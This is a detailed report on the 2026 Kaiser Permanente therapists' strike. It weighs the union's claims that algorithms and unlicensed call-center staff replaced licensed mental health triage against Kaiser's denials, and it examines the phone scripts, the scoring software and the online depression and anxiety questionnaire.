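# The dispute over AI in Kaiser Permanente's mental health care: the therapists' claims and Kaiser's denial

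## The March 2026 strike and the two sides' statements

On 18 March 2026, about 2,400 mental health workers at Kaiser Permanente, a large California health care organization, stopped work for a day in Northern California. The strike drew national attention to a dispute between Kaiser and its therapists' union over who, or what, assesses patients when they first ask for help. The union says that Kaiser is replacing therapists with artificial intelligence (AI). Kaiser says that this is false.

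Kaiser is a nonprofit based in Oakland. *AI in the mental health care workforce is met with fear, pushback* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) notes that Kaiser is both an insurer and a direct provider of care. Members pay premiums to Kaiser and see doctors and therapists who work for it. Kaiser also contracts with outside therapists and online therapy companies, which make up its external provider network. So when a member asks for therapy, the same organization decides what to offer and pays for it.

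The therapists' union, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), has 19,000 members in California and Hawaii, including more than 4,700 mental health professionals at Kaiser in California. The 2,400 in this dispute are the psychologists, social workers, and marriage and family therapists in Kaiser's Northern California region, which has about 4.6 million patients.

### The strike

Talks on a new contract for the therapists began in July 2025, and the existing one expired at the end of September. The two sides met for the 29th time on 12 March 2026 without reaching an agreement. Members had already authorized a strike. In February, the union reported that 92% of those who voted were in favor, according to KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning*.

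NUHW called the strike for 24 hours, from 6 a.m. on Wednesday 18 March to 6 a.m. on Thursday, with picket lines in Oakland, Sacramento, Fresno, Santa Clara and Santa Rosa. (A local television station gave the hours as 6 a.m. to 6 p.m., but the nurses' announcement also lists 24 hours.) More than 23,000 Kaiser nurses joined in a sympathy strike. Their union, the California Nurses Association, was also worried about AI. In National Nurses United's *Kaiser nurses to hold 24-hour sympathy strike March 18*, a board member accused executives of trying to push "untested and potentially unsafe or ineffective A.I." on patients. A union of stationary engineers, who maintain the buildings, also announced a sympathy strike. Kaiser kept its facilities open and warned that it might have to postpone some appointments.

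Legally, this was an unfair labor practice strike. An unfair labor practice is conduct by an employer or a union that US labor law forbids, such as refusing to bargain over a change in working conditions. NUHW had filed a charge that Kaiser overhauled its mental health triage system without bargaining over the change. The charge therefore does not depend on whether the new system contains any AI, although most headlines were about AI. In *A strike by therapists spotlights a growing concern* (Chatterjee, 2026), Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a licensed clinical social worker in Oakland who did triage for Kaiser from 2019 until May 2025, said the strike was partly about "the erosion of licensed triage."

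### The union's charge

NUHW wrote at the top of its strike announcement that Kaiser "is using A.I. to replace the work of therapists." This summary of the union's case combines three separate claims that need different evidence.

NUHW claims that software already does work that therapists used to do. Patients who think they have anxiety or depression can fill in an online questionnaire, which Kaiser calls an e-visit, and get a recommendation for care. In a second release, issued after the nurses had joined, the union wrote that these patients "have a form of artificial intelligence make those decisions."

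Another claim is that unlicensed staff do therapists' work with the help of an algorithm. The union says that since early 2024, most people who phone for mental health care have reached a call-center worker who reads out scripted questions. In a fact sheet for San Francisco's Board of Supervisors in July, NUHW (2026) described these workers as people who "ask scripted questions and feed answers into an AI algorithm." In this account a person is on the line throughout, but the union objects that the person has no clinical license and that judgments are made by following a set of rules.

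NUHW's remaining claim is that Kaiser is preparing "to not just replace work done by therapists, but to replace therapists themselves." Marcucci-Morris told KQED, the San Francisco public broadcaster, that many members fear a shift "into full-blown therapy" by chat. The main evidence is that Kaiser has declined in bargaining to promise that new technology will assist therapists and not replace them. The union sometimes says the replacement has already begun. In a heading in its July fact sheet, NUHW describes Kaiser as "already using AI to replace therapist jobs," but the only examples under that heading are of triage, not therapy. On the day of the strike, AP's *2,400 Kaiser mental health professionals strike in Northern California over AI concerns* stated flatly that Kaiser does not currently use AI for therapy.

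The union's account of AI's role has changed over time. In its first announcement, it said "most patients" had to answer yes-or-no prompts while "telephone operators and artificial intelligence decide the next step." In its second release, it changed "most" to "many", said the operators decided what kind of appointment a caller should get, and mentioned AI only in connection with the questionnaire. By July it again linked the operators to AI, this time an "AI algorithm". But in its formal complaint to state and federal regulators, sent three weeks after the fact sheet, NUHW (2026) called the e-visit "a digital, automated algorithm" and used the term artificial intelligence only when citing or paraphrasing California law.

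Carolyn Staehle, a Kaiser therapist in San Francisco, said in the second release that Kaiser would not disclose what technology is behind the questionnaire. She argued that whatever Kaiser calls it, "it's not a human being making these potentially life and death decisions." This is the union's most defensible argument, since it would hold even if the e-visit used only simple arithmetic.

### Kaiser's denial

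Kaiser responded in a message to the therapists two days before the strike, sent on behalf of its regional head of human resources, Lionel Sims, and Sims's counterpart at the affiliated doctors' group. Kaiser Permanente (2026) called the claim that it intends to replace its clinicians with AI "categorically untrue" and added, "AI does not replace human assessment. It does not make care decisions." Its spokespeople have since repeated versions of those two sentences. Kaiser also denied to KQED (2026) that it was using AI to replace therapists.

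Kaiser's denial also has three parts, but they do not match the union's three claims. To show that it is not replacing therapists, Kaiser said it had increased its number of licensed mental health clinicians in Northern California by 25% over five years and had never had a reduction in force there. Those figures are relevant to the fear that therapists will be replaced, but not to who does triage, because an employer can take a task away from its therapists and still hire more of them for other work. Kaiser's denial about AI also does not address the use of unlicensed staff with a script, unless the script counts as AI.

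Kaiser's later statements were more specific. In July, Kaiser spokesperson Lena Howland wrote in an email about the questionnaire that the e-visit "does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions, or determine medical necessity," according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026). Howland gave no further details of the technology. San Jose Inside reported a plainer denial from Kaiser, that the "Digital Automated Screenings" in its e-visits are not AI. In September, Kaiser was still telling reporters that it does not use AI to make clinical decisions or to replace licensed clinicians, according to KALW's *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care* (2026).

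Kaiser does not deny all use of AI in mental health care. KQED reported in December 2025 that Kaiser already had software that takes notes and summarizes sessions, and management says such tools give clinicians more time with patients. In spring 2026, Kaiser was also evaluating products from Limbic, a British company that makes mental health chatbots, but said none was in use.

### Triage, algorithms and AI

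Triage is the first assessment of a patient's symptoms and risk, and it determines who sees the patient and how soon. At Kaiser in Northern California, triage clinicians, who are licensed therapists, psychologists or social workers, used to do this assessment. NUHW described a typical call in its July complaint. In 10 to 15 minutes with a new patient, the clinician took a brief history, asked about self-harm and harm to others, considered the patient's tone of voice and pace of speech, and formed a preliminary diagnosis. The clinician then chose the next step: the emergency room, an urgent appointment within 48 hours, a routine one within 10 business days, or a referral elsewhere, such as to addiction medicine.

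California's rules for health plans define triage as an assessment, through communication with a doctor, registered nurse or other qualified health professional, to determine how urgently a person needs care. Under that definition, a form or a clerk cannot perform triage, and the union concludes that Kaiser is breaking the law. In its reply to the supervisors, Kaiser instead described the call-center workers as clerical staff who make appointments and the e-visit as "an additional path to getting care," according to KQED's *‘Unacceptable’: San Francisco Officials Question Kaiser’s Approach to AI in Mental Health* (2026).

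An algorithm is any set of rules that turns answers into a result. The simplest kind relevant here is a fixed scoring rule, where somebody decides in advance how many points each answer earns and what follows from each total. The same answers always lead to the same result, and anyone who has the rule can check it by hand.

In machine learning, developers instead give a program many past cases, such as patients' answers and what later happened to those patients, and the program calculates how much weight each answer should carry. Nobody writes the rule beforehand, and it may be hard to explain even to the developers. The program can pick up patterns that a simple total misses, but also errors in the past cases.

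Current chatbots are another application of machine learning. Unlike scoring rules, they generate text, so patients can describe their problems in their own words and get replies that were not written in advance. Limbic's patient chatbot, Limbic Care, offers cognitive behavioral therapy techniques to someone who cannot sleep at three in the morning.

This report uses "AI" in its current ordinary technical sense, which covers machine learning and chatbots but not the fixed scoring rule. The union often uses the word for anything automated. California's law on utilization review (a health plan's decision to approve, change, delay or deny care on grounds of medical necessity) falls in between, defining AI as a machine-based system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs." Whether adding up points counts as inferring is debatable, but the same provision also covers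 any "algorithm, or other software tool", so the answer may not matter much under that law.

### Scoring the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7

Kaiser drew most of the e-visit's questions on symptoms from two standard questionnaires, so both come up throughout the dispute. The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) measures the severity of depression with nine questions, and the Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7 (GAD-7) measures the severity of anxiety with seven. Both ask how often a problem has bothered the person over the last two weeks and offer the same four answers: not at all (0 points), several days (1), more than half the days (2) and nearly every day (3). The highest possible score is 27 on the PHQ-9 and 21 on the GAD-7. The usual cut-offs divide the totals as follows.

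| Severity | PHQ-9 (depression) | GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 0–4 | 0–4 |
| Mild | 5–9 | 5–9 |
| Moderate | 10–14 | 10–14 |
| Moderately severe | 15–19 | no such band |
| Severe | 20–27 | 15–21 |

The PHQ-9's questions cover low mood, sleep, appetite and concentration, among other things. The ninth question is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself, so a patient can have a low total and still give an answer that calls for a prompt conversation. NUHW pointed out to the regulators that a score of 9 counts as mild and a score of 10 as moderate, though the two patients may be in nearly the same state. Clinicians use the totals as a reason to ask more questions, not as a diagnosis.

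### How both statements could be true

In an invented example, an online form shows patients who score 9 or lower on the PHQ-9 a link to an online program, and lets those who score 10 or higher also book a Kaiser therapist. One patient answers "several days" to five questions, "more than half the days" to two, and "not at all" to the other two, including the question about self-harm. The score is 5 + 4 + 0 = 9, or mild depression, so within seconds the patient sees only the link. If the patient had answered "more than half the days" instead of "several days" to one more question, they could also have booked a therapist.

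Kaiser could truthfully say that AI made no care decision in this case. The software added nine numbers and compared the total with a cut-off. It did not learn from data or generate text. Kaiser could also say that the form only made a recommendation, that the patient could ignore the link and phone instead, and that any diagnosis was still up to a clinician.

The union could say, just as truthfully, that an automated system had taken over a therapist's work, and that the system was AI if "AI" means software that does what a trained person used to do. A few years earlier, a licensed clinician would have spent 10 minutes or more on the phone with this patient and might have heard something that the nine answers left out. Now a cut-off determined what the patient was offered, without a clinician's involvement.

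"Replace" is as ambiguous as "AI". Marcucci-Morris lost the triage work but kept a job at Kaiser, so the union can say Kaiser replaced a therapist's work, and Kaiser can say it did not replace any therapist.

It is uncertain how well the example fits the real e-visit, because Kaiser has not published the rule or said what kind of software applies it. Different definitions of AI also cannot explain everything Kaiser has said. In August 2026 another spokesperson, Kathleen Chambers, said in *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) that licensed clinicians make the decisions on assessment, triage and treatment. The article was written for Capital & Main, a nonprofit publication that NUHW helps to fund. Chambers's statement does not use the word AI, so its truth depends on whether a licensed clinician decides where a patient goes after the phone call or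 the questionnaire, however AI is defined.

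## Phone screening by operators who follow a script

Whistleblowers gave NUHW photographs of Kaiser's call-center scripts, which provide some documentary evidence about who decides where callers go next. The union included the photographs in a complaint it filed in July 2025 with California's Department of Managed Health Care (DMHC), the state regulator of health plans. NUHW (2025) accused Kaiser of using clerks to triage mental health patients in Northern California. It had filed a similar complaint in April about Southern California, where clerks also type patients' answers into scoring software. Most of the public detail about the phone screening comes from these two complaints, and therefore from the union. The union says Kaiser refused to give it the scripts.

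### Triage before January 2024

Until the end of 2023, new patients in Northern California who phoned for help spoke to a triage clinician, usually for 10 to 15 minutes. In many areas Kaiser hired therapists specifically for this work, and their teams formed a specialty within the psychiatry department. In smaller areas, the therapists who did triage also did emergency psychiatric work in hospitals.

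These therapists already had graduate degrees and licenses, but Kaiser trained them further. A new triage clinician spent four weeks watching an experienced one take calls, and then the experienced clinician watched the new one take them. New clinicians had to learn which symptoms required which level of care and how to book each kind of appointment. The union says they generally took a year to become fully competent.

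When a parent called about a child, the clinician could ask about changes in sleep, appetite and activity. The union considers this especially important because children at high risk rarely tell their parents that they are depressed or suicidal, and parents may not think to mention lost friendships or poor hygiene unless someone asks. Clinicians also told patients what to expect next, including how to fill in an online questionnaire before the first appointment and how to start with an outside therapist.

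This is a union's description of work its own members lost, and it contains no figures on how often triage clinicians misjudged a caller.

### A call to the new line

In January 2024, Kaiser set up a central phone line for mental health care in Northern California. Patients who phone a local clinic now reach a regional call center staffed by telephone service representatives (TSRs) who work from home. The job requires a high school diploma but no clinical training or license. TSRs use the title "Mental Health Representative" when they introduce themselves, and therapists told the union that many callers take them for therapists. At first Kaiser sent only new patients to the call center, but since February 2025 it has sent returning patients there too.

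The TSR reads from a branching script, in which the answer to one question determines whether there is another. A caller gets one to four questions, and the union says the call typically takes less than three minutes. The first question for adults is about thoughts of wanting to hurt themselves or someone else, now or in the last five days. Callers who say that anxiety or depression is a concern also get questions from the PHQ-9 about their symptoms over the past two weeks. One version of the script includes a question about hearing voices that tell the caller to hurt someone, which therapists recognize as a screen for psychosis. Parents calling about a child get questions about suicidal thoughts, self-harm, harm to others and abuse. The TSR enters the answers in the patient's medical record.

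The call can then end in several ways. The table gives the main ones as NUHW describes them.

| Next step | When the TSR chooses it |
|---|---|
| Immediate transfer to a licensed clinician at Kaiser's Regional Triage Center | The caller reports thoughts of harming themselves or others |
| Urgent appointment with a therapist within 48 hours (since April 2025) | The caller seems to be at risk but not in immediate crisis |
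| Routine first appointment within 10 business days | The answers suggest no urgent need |
| Referral to the external provider network | The caller's symptoms seem mild to moderate |
| Booking in ADAPT, Kaiser's short therapy program for depression and anxiety | The caller's symptoms seem mild to moderate |

TSRs can also send callers to health education classes or to a specialty department such as addiction medicine.

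The transfer in the first row takes little judgment, since a "yes" to the question about harm is enough. It is harder to decide that someone's depression is mild to moderate. Kaiser's eligibility rule for ADAPT refers to severity on the PHQ-9, which takes nine answers to score, but a TSR asks four questions at most and so has to rely on a shortcut in the script or an impression of the caller. Therapists also reported that TSRs were booking patients into a trial program for specific phobias. NUHW compared this to a receptionist asking a few questions about symptoms and then enrolling the patient in a diabetes program before any doctor has run a test.

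The union's best evidence about urgency is a photographed message to staff from Mary Pacheco, a psychologist and manager in Kaiser's Oakland psychiatry department. She told them that TSRs could book an urgent appointment directly if patients said they were feeling worse or asked for one. Therapists who see urgent patients confirmed that this was happening. The message shows that an unlicensed worker can decide how soon a patient sees a therapist. But giving an urgent appointment to anyone who asks involves little assessment, so the message also partly supports Kaiser's description of the work as clerical. The union objects that no clinician checks whether such a patient will be safe for the next two days. Patients who need an urgent appointment but do not know to ask for one are at least as much of a concern.

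### A suicide attempt outside the five-day window

NUHW described one case in detail. On 12 March 2025, a Kaiser therapist in Northern California learned at a new patient's first appointment that the patient had attempted suicide about a month earlier. The patient had phoned Kaiser roughly a week after the attempt. The therapist reported the case on a form that union members use to tell management about unsafe conditions, and the union later interviewed the therapist for more details.

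By this account, the TSR followed the adult script. The patient answered "no" to the question about thoughts of self-harm in the last five days, so the TSR did not transfer the call and booked a routine appointment more than a week away (the therapist wrote "a couple weeks later" on the form). Between the call and the appointment, the patient had persistent thoughts of self-harm. Within minutes of starting the appointment, the therapist placed the patient on an involuntary 72-hour psychiatric hold. An ambulance took the patient to the emergency room, and the hospital admitted them.

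The TSR seems to have done exactly what Kaiser asked, but the scripted question was flawed. It covered only five days, a period that therapists say no research supports for suicide screening, and it covered the patient's thoughts but not their actions. Kaiser's script for children is better on both points because it covers two weeks and includes whether the child has hurt themselves. If the adult script had used the same wording, a truthful answer would have been "yes", and the TSR would have had to transfer the patient to a licensed clinician at once.

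So Kaiser could probably have identified this patient's risk by rewording one question in the script and leaving the TSR on the phone. This weakens the case as an argument about licenses but doesn't defeat it, because a clinician could have gone beyond that question and asked why the patient was calling now or whether they had ever attempted suicide. The patient might still have said "no", as people also do to clinicians. The public account of the call rests on what the patient told the therapist and the therapist told the union.

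### The 70 reports

The union says therapists reported more than 70 examples of bad outcomes from the new triage system between January and mid-July 2025. It published only the March case in detail and summarized the rest by type. In some, the screening missed high-risk patients. Others involved delays, as when TSRs overlooked addiction and booked the patient with a general therapist, who referred them to the addiction department up to 10 business days later. TSRs also sent patients with severe symptoms to outside therapists, who sent them back to Kaiser. Therapists doing first appointments said they were seeing an unprecedented number of people with eating disorders, psychosis or cognitive disorders who needed a different specialist.

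Another complaint was that TSRs let callers talk at length about past trauma without knowing how to guide the conversation. This seems to conflict with the claim that calls last less than three minutes, though both could be true if a minority of calls run long.

Individual therapists have given similar accounts. Brittany Beard, a Kaiser therapist in the Bay Area, said in NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente patients seeking mental health care throughout California are being triaged* that more patients were arriving with severe conditions that should have been treated sooner. Harimandir Khalsa, one of the triage clinicians Kaiser still employs in Walnut Creek, takes almost two dozen calls on a typical day. Khalsa told Romeo that as many as a third are from patients who have struggled to get appropriate care. Some say they have been "sent all over the place."

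Therapists are well placed to notice mistakes, because they are often the first to assess the patient properly. The March therapist also reported the case to management at the time, well before the union's complaint. But 70 reports cannot show how often the screening goes wrong. The union says that Kaiser uses the system to triage thousands of patients each week. If that means only 2,000, TSRs dealt with about 56,000 callers in the 28 weeks that the reports cover, and 70 bad outcomes would be one in 800. The true number of bad outcomes could be far higher, because therapists do not report every case and never see patients who gave up before the appointment. The union called the 70 examples "just a snapshot."

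The reports also can't be used to compare the new system with the old one. Triage clinicians must have missed some suicidal patients and sent others to the wrong program too, but nobody has published a count of those errors from before 2024. The reports come from people who want the triage work back. That is a reason to want an independent check, but it doesn't make the reports false.

Another difficulty is that a therapist may not know how a patient got an appointment. Marcucci-Morris told CalMatters that patients now arrive with more acute symptoms because "the app, AI, an algorithm, or an unlicensed telephone operator" wrongly decided that they could wait. These routes have different faults, and some of the patients may have come through the e-visit without ever speaking to a TSR.

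### Scoring software in Southern California

Kaiser started moving triage from therapists to clerks earlier in Southern California, in 2019. In its April complaint, NUHW (2025) wrote that calls there take less than five minutes. A clerk asks yes-or-no questions about symptoms, past treatment and thoughts of suicide or homicide, and enters the answers in software (formerly known as Tridiuum) from Lucet, a behavioral health company. The software calculates an acuity score, which measures how severe the patient's condition is, and prompts the clerk to book a particular kind of care.

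The union had Kaiser's own documents on the phone screening. One slide lists "Built in logic and algorithm that identifies acuity range of patient" among the screening's features and says that it prompts the call-center agent to book with the appropriate provider. According to a 75-page training presentation for clerks, dated November 2024, the software's result determines whether the clerk offers a patient Rula (an outside therapy company), a Lucet provider, ADAPT or "internal services", meaning Kaiser's own therapists. Clerks were supposed to screen patients so they could offer the first three options before booking anyone internally.

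The presentation also shows that the software's result was not binding. If patients declined the screening, the clerk followed local booking rules. If the software pointed to ADAPT or an outside company and the patient preferred a Kaiser therapist, the clerk had to record the appointment the patient turned down before booking internally. However, most people who call for help probably take the clerk's first offer, which the software determined.

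Kaiser wrote these documents to train and inform its staff, so they are stronger evidence than the therapists' recollections. They establish that software rated the severity of patients' conditions and steered patients accordingly, but they do not show whether the ratings were correct.

The union again relied on therapists for its claims about accuracy. It said that the system routinely booked suicidal patients into ADAPT, a program of about eight video sessions of 20 to 30 minutes each for patients with mild to moderate conditions. The union said these patients included people who scored 3 or more on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a five-point scale on which 3 means active suicidal thoughts without a plan or an intention to act. Zhane Sandoval, a counselor in the program, said in NUHW's *Kaiser Permanente is illegally using unlicensed clerical staff and algorithm* that getting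 a patient who was too ill for it was "a frighteningly common occurrence." Sandoval was then on hunger strike, in the sixth month of a strike by Kaiser's Southern California therapists. The complaint does not include the number of such patients.

### Kaiser's reply

Kaiser gave its fullest answer after the April complaint, when spokesperson Kathleen Chambers called the allegations "simply false", according to Anderson in *Healthcare union alleges Kaiser Permanente illegally uses unlicensed clerks*. Chambers described the clerks' role as "strictly administrative" and said that they make no clinical determinations and that only qualified clinicians assess patients and decide on treatment. She said Kaiser trains the clerks to involve clinical staff when a caller needs immediate care, and uses the screening questions to direct patients to "the most suitable and efficient type of appointment."

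Both sides agree that a clerk asks questions about the patient's state of mind and that the answers affect which appointment the patient gets. They disagree over whether choosing the appointment is a clinical decision. This is also the main legal question, because California law lets unlicensed staff ask callers questions but not use the answers to assess them.

In its complaint, NUHW argues that if the clerks do not decide, and in most cases no clinician looks at the answers, then the algorithm must be deciding. Kaiser could reply that the rule only sorts callers and that a clinician makes the real decision at the first appointment. That may be good enough for many patients, but it does not help someone whose first appointment comes too late, like the patient in March.

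Kaiser has also treated these questions as more than clerical in some settings. According to the July complaint, a patient who walks into a Northern California mental health clinic for the first time sees a licensed clinician on duty rather than the receptionist. In a February 2025 report on Kaiser, which the union quotes, DMHC wrote that patients in Southern California "are then triaged to determine disposition" and said this happens through the phone screening. It added that Kaiser's doctors' group had said the 10-day deadline "applies to intake, not triage." That is the regulator's paraphrase, but it suggests that people at Kaiser have called the screening "triage" when it suited them.

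Kaiser's claim about emergencies is better supported. NUHW itself wrote that TSRs have instructions to transfer anyone who reports thoughts of harming themselves or others. But this safeguard works only if the screening question gets callers to report those thoughts.

The two sides also dispute whether Kaiser limits the length of calls. Fred Seavey, the union's research director, told Anderson that Kaiser instructs clerks to finish in two and a half minutes. Chambers said there is no time requirement and that Kaiser monitors average call times only to plan staffing. She did not give the average.

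### The data Kaiser has offered

In a 2025 report to DMHC on reforms it had promised under a settlement two years earlier, Kaiser said it had met or exceeded the access requirements for initial, follow-up, urgent and non-urgent care between December 2024 and March 2025, with results ranging from 89% to 100%. It also said that its central call centers would spare patients redundant steps before treatment. If this works, it is a real advantage, because patients who can't get through on the phone benefit little from having licensed clinicians answer the calls.

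But these figures measure whether patients got an appointment on time for the category Kaiser had put them in, not whether the category was right. If Kaiser classifies a patient who needs help within 48 hours as routine and offers an appointment on the ninth business day, the appointment counts as timely, and the March patient's may well have been counted that way.

Kaiser also reported that it had done more than 20,000 audits of treatment plans and now checks more patient charts for suicide risk assessment, but the entry on suicide risk gives no results from those checks. DMHC had found in February 2025 that Kaiser failed to demonstrate enough oversight of suicide screening to ensure that it met professional standards. That finding concerned Kaiser's quality control rather than who answers the phone. Courthouse News' *Kaiser accused of illegally using clerical staff, algorithms to triage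 suicidal patients* (2025) noted that the state had not explicitly cited Kaiser for its use of clerks and algorithms.

Kaiser should have the data to settle much of this dispute. TSRs record callers' answers in the medical record, and therapists assess the same patients at the first appointment. Kaiser could count how often therapists found that a patient screened as routine was in urgent need, and compare that rate with the rate from before 2024, when clinicians did the triage. Its public replies to the union have not included such a comparison.

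### Whether any of this is AI

In Northern California, where the 2026 strike took place, the evidence suggests that a person reads from a script. The script is an algorithm in the broad sense, but Kaiser could print it on paper. Nothing in the photographs, as the union describes them, involves software that learns from data or generates text. The July 2025 complaint does not mention AI or an algorithm, and it says that the TSRs themselves make the decisions. The union's press release about the complaint said that they "use an algorithm", and a year later, in its complaint about the e-visit, NUHW wrote that the scripted questions "are part of an algorithm." Neither document gives evidence that the phone system had changed.

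Some Northern California calls may also involve scoring software. Anderson reported that Kaiser facilities have been adopting Lucet's algorithm since 2019, to varying extents. But the July 2025 complaint mentions Lucet only as the questionnaire that patients fill in online before their first appointment.

Software certainly plays a part in Southern California, but it is unclear what kind. Lucet said that it does not use generative AI or large language models (the technology behind chatbots) for clinical decision-making. It could still calculate the acuity score with a statistical model trained on past patients, which would count as AI in the sense used here. Chambers went further, saying that the screening tool does not use AI at all. No public evidence contradicts this, and a simple scoring rule would be enough to do what Kaiser's slide describes, but outsiders cannot check without the scoring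 method.

The phone screening is therefore poor evidence that Kaiser is replacing therapists with AI, and much better evidence that it has replaced licensed workers with unlicensed ones for the first conversation with a patient. There are clearer signs of AI on Kaiser's medical advice lines, though there it assessed nurses rather than patients. Nurses who answer those calls said that Kaiser had used AI to rate their empathy and tone of voice, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care* (2026).

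## The online questionnaire for anxiety and depression

In Kaiser's e-visit, a patient answers multiple-choice questions online and gets a recommendation for care, with no operator involved. If software has taken over any of the therapists' triage work in Northern California, the e-visit is the most likely place.

Kaiser introduced the questionnaire in late 2023, shortly before it moved mental health calls to the regional call center. Most of what the public knows about it comes from the complaint that NUHW (2026) sent to state and federal regulators on 20 July 2026, which lists every question and includes screenshots. The complaint is good evidence of what patients see, since Kaiser members in the region can log in and check, but it is weaker evidence of what Kaiser does with the answers.

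### What the patient sees

In Kaiser's patient portal, a member opens the e-visit tab and picks a symptom from a list, where "Anxiety and Depression" comes just below "Acne". On the next page, Kaiser warns that this e-visit is for non-urgent concerns only. It tells patients to call 911 or go to the nearest hospital in an emergency, and to phone their local mental health clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms. NUHW objects that people with psychosis may not recognize their symptoms. In the page's last paragraph, Kaiser warns that "treatment decisions are based on your answers" and that inaccurate answers can be harmful.

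Patients who continue learn that the questionnaire will give "important health information to your doctor" and that their answers will go into their medical record. They confirm that they live in Northern California and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist. They then answer 15 questions about the past two weeks, spread over three pages. Each question has the standard four answer choices, from "not at all" to "nearly every day".

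| Page | From the PHQ-9 (depression) | From the GAD-7 (anxiety) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Little interest or pleasure; feeling down or hopeless | Feeling nervous or on edge; being unable to stop worrying |
| 2 | Sleep; tiredness; appetite; feeling like a failure; concentration; moving slowly or being fidgety | None |
| 3 | None | Worrying too much; trouble relaxing; restlessness; irritability; fear that something awful might happen |

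None of the questions is about past treatment, earlier suicide attempts, alcohol or drugs, or how the patient is coping at work or at home. A triage clinician could ask about any of these. Still, the e-visit measures severity more thoroughly than the phone script, which has four questions at most, though it is less thorough about danger.

### The question Kaiser left out

The e-visit includes eight of the PHQ-9's nine questions. It leaves out the ninth, about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself.

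NUHW complains that the questionnaire therefore "deviates from the actual PHQ-9 instrument and scoring." This is true but not a strong criticism, because the eight-question version is also a standard questionnaire, the PHQ-8. Its highest score is 24 instead of 27, and its severity bands start at the same scores, according to *Digitally managing depression*, a 2024 trial of a remote treatment. A January 2026 paper, *The WONE Index as a Multidimensional Assessment of Stress Resilience*, describes the two versions as nearly equally accurate. Few people report thoughts of death or self-harm, so leaving out the question about them changes few totals.

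The union also objects that the e-visit does not screen for suicide risk. Research on the PHQ-8 doesn't answer this objection because it is about measuring depression. Researchers often drop the ninth question because they can't respond to the answer. *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms* (2025) recommends the PHQ-8 for internet research where nobody can follow up immediately. *Excess Burden of Depression among HIV-Infected Persons Receiving Medical Care* (2014) omitted the question because some interviewers had no training in mental health. Neither reason applies to Kaiser, whose phone operators already transfer callers who report thoughts of self-harm to licensed clinicians at the Regional Triage Center. The e-visit could send patients there too.

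Instead, Kaiser relies on the warning on the first page. Patients have to decide for themselves whether their thoughts are serious enough to leave the form and call. Someone who skims the warning goes on to 15 questions, none of which is about self-harm. On the phone, the operator at least asks about self-harm, though the scripted question is badly worded.

The question could save a life, but one argument for leaving it out is that it causes many false alarms. The 2023 Spanish validation study *Utility of PHQ-2, PHQ-8 and PHQ-9 for detecting major depression* cites research on 841 patients with depression, in which the ninth question flagged 41.1% as at risk of suicide and a specialized scale flagged 13.4%. If Kaiser had a clinician phone everyone who answered positively, perhaps two-thirds of the calls would be unnecessary, but each of those would take only a few minutes.

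Other clinics do ask about thoughts of death or self-harm online. Sattler and McGovern (2024), in *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality*, studied 33 clinics in Northern California that sent patients the PHQ-9 before their visits. They examined 1,683 records of patients who reported such thoughts, which was 0.9% of completed questionnaires. Compared with patients who had answered in the clinic, those who had answered online had 2.4 times the odds of later completing the Columbia suicide scale and 77% lower odds of a referral to psychiatry. Sattler and McGovern concluded that moving the questionnaire online did not sacrifice safety, although they compared what clinicians did and not what later happened to the patients. These patients also had a visit coming up, so a clinician was going to see them anyway.

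Researchers studying ADAPT, Kaiser's own short therapy program, counted any answer above "not at all" to the ninth question as a high risk of suicide and excluded those patients, according to a copy of the study's registry entry on the website Syfrah. The e-visit cannot distinguish those patients from others. In its February 2025 report on Kaiser, DMHC wrote that professional standards require suicide screening during triage and intake, and it cited guidance that lists the PHQ-9 as a suitable tool. Kaiser could reply that the e-visit is neither triage nor intake, and that a clinician will ask about suicide at the first appointment, though this is little help to patients who never book one.

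### Four test runs

Between 23 April and 8 June 2026, Kaiser members filled in the questionnaire four times with symptoms of different severity. NUHW published the results in its complaint.

| Date (2026) | Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 14 (moderate) | 13 (moderate) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 1 June | 7 (mild) | 7 (mild) | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
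| 5 June | 24 (severe) | 21 (severe) | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |
| 8 June | 1 (minimal) | 1 (minimal) | Stress management support, self-care apps or health education classes |

Meru Health and Two Chairs are outside companies in Kaiser's network. On 8 June, the questionnaire ended after the first page, so those scores come from only four questions.

NUHW overstated its case when it wrote that the member with minimal symptoms "was denied therapy", because the results page also gave the option of contacting the local mental health clinic. The union has a better case about members with mild or moderate results. They could either click the link to Meru Health or choose "I do not want to book an appointment", but they got no link to a Kaiser therapist.

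The first page seems to be a filter, which is a recognized method. The Spanish validation study recommends starting with the two questions on low mood and loss of interest, and continuing only if the patient scores at least 2. A filter spares people with few symptoms a longer form, but it can also miss symptoms. Suppose a patient scores 1 on those two questions and 1 for anxiety on the first page. The patient would never see the six depression questions on the second page, even if the answer to all of them would have been "nearly every day". The full depression score would have been 1 + 18 = 19, one point below severe. Such an extreme case must be rare. A more plausible case is a patient who mainly notices exhaustion and bad sleep and would have reached a moderate score.

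For patients who pass the filter, scores of 7 and 14 both led to Meru Health, although the usual boundary between mild and moderate depression falls between them. The e-visit would therefore probably give the same result to NUHW's two patients with scores of 9 and 10. The union's objection applies instead to whatever cut-off decides who can book a Kaiser therapist. If the depression score alone decides this, the cut-off is somewhere from 15 to 24.

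The most worrying result came on 5 June, when the member answered "nearly every day" to all 15 questions and still got only links for booking an appointment, with no indication of how soon it should be. NUHW argues that such a patient may need emergency care or an appointment within 48 hours. On the phone, a patient can get an urgent appointment just by saying that they feel worse. Kaiser could answer that the e-visit is for non-urgent concerns and that even the highest score does not prove an emergency. But people in severe distress may not follow instructions on a web page, and the highest score is a good reason for a clinician to phone and check.

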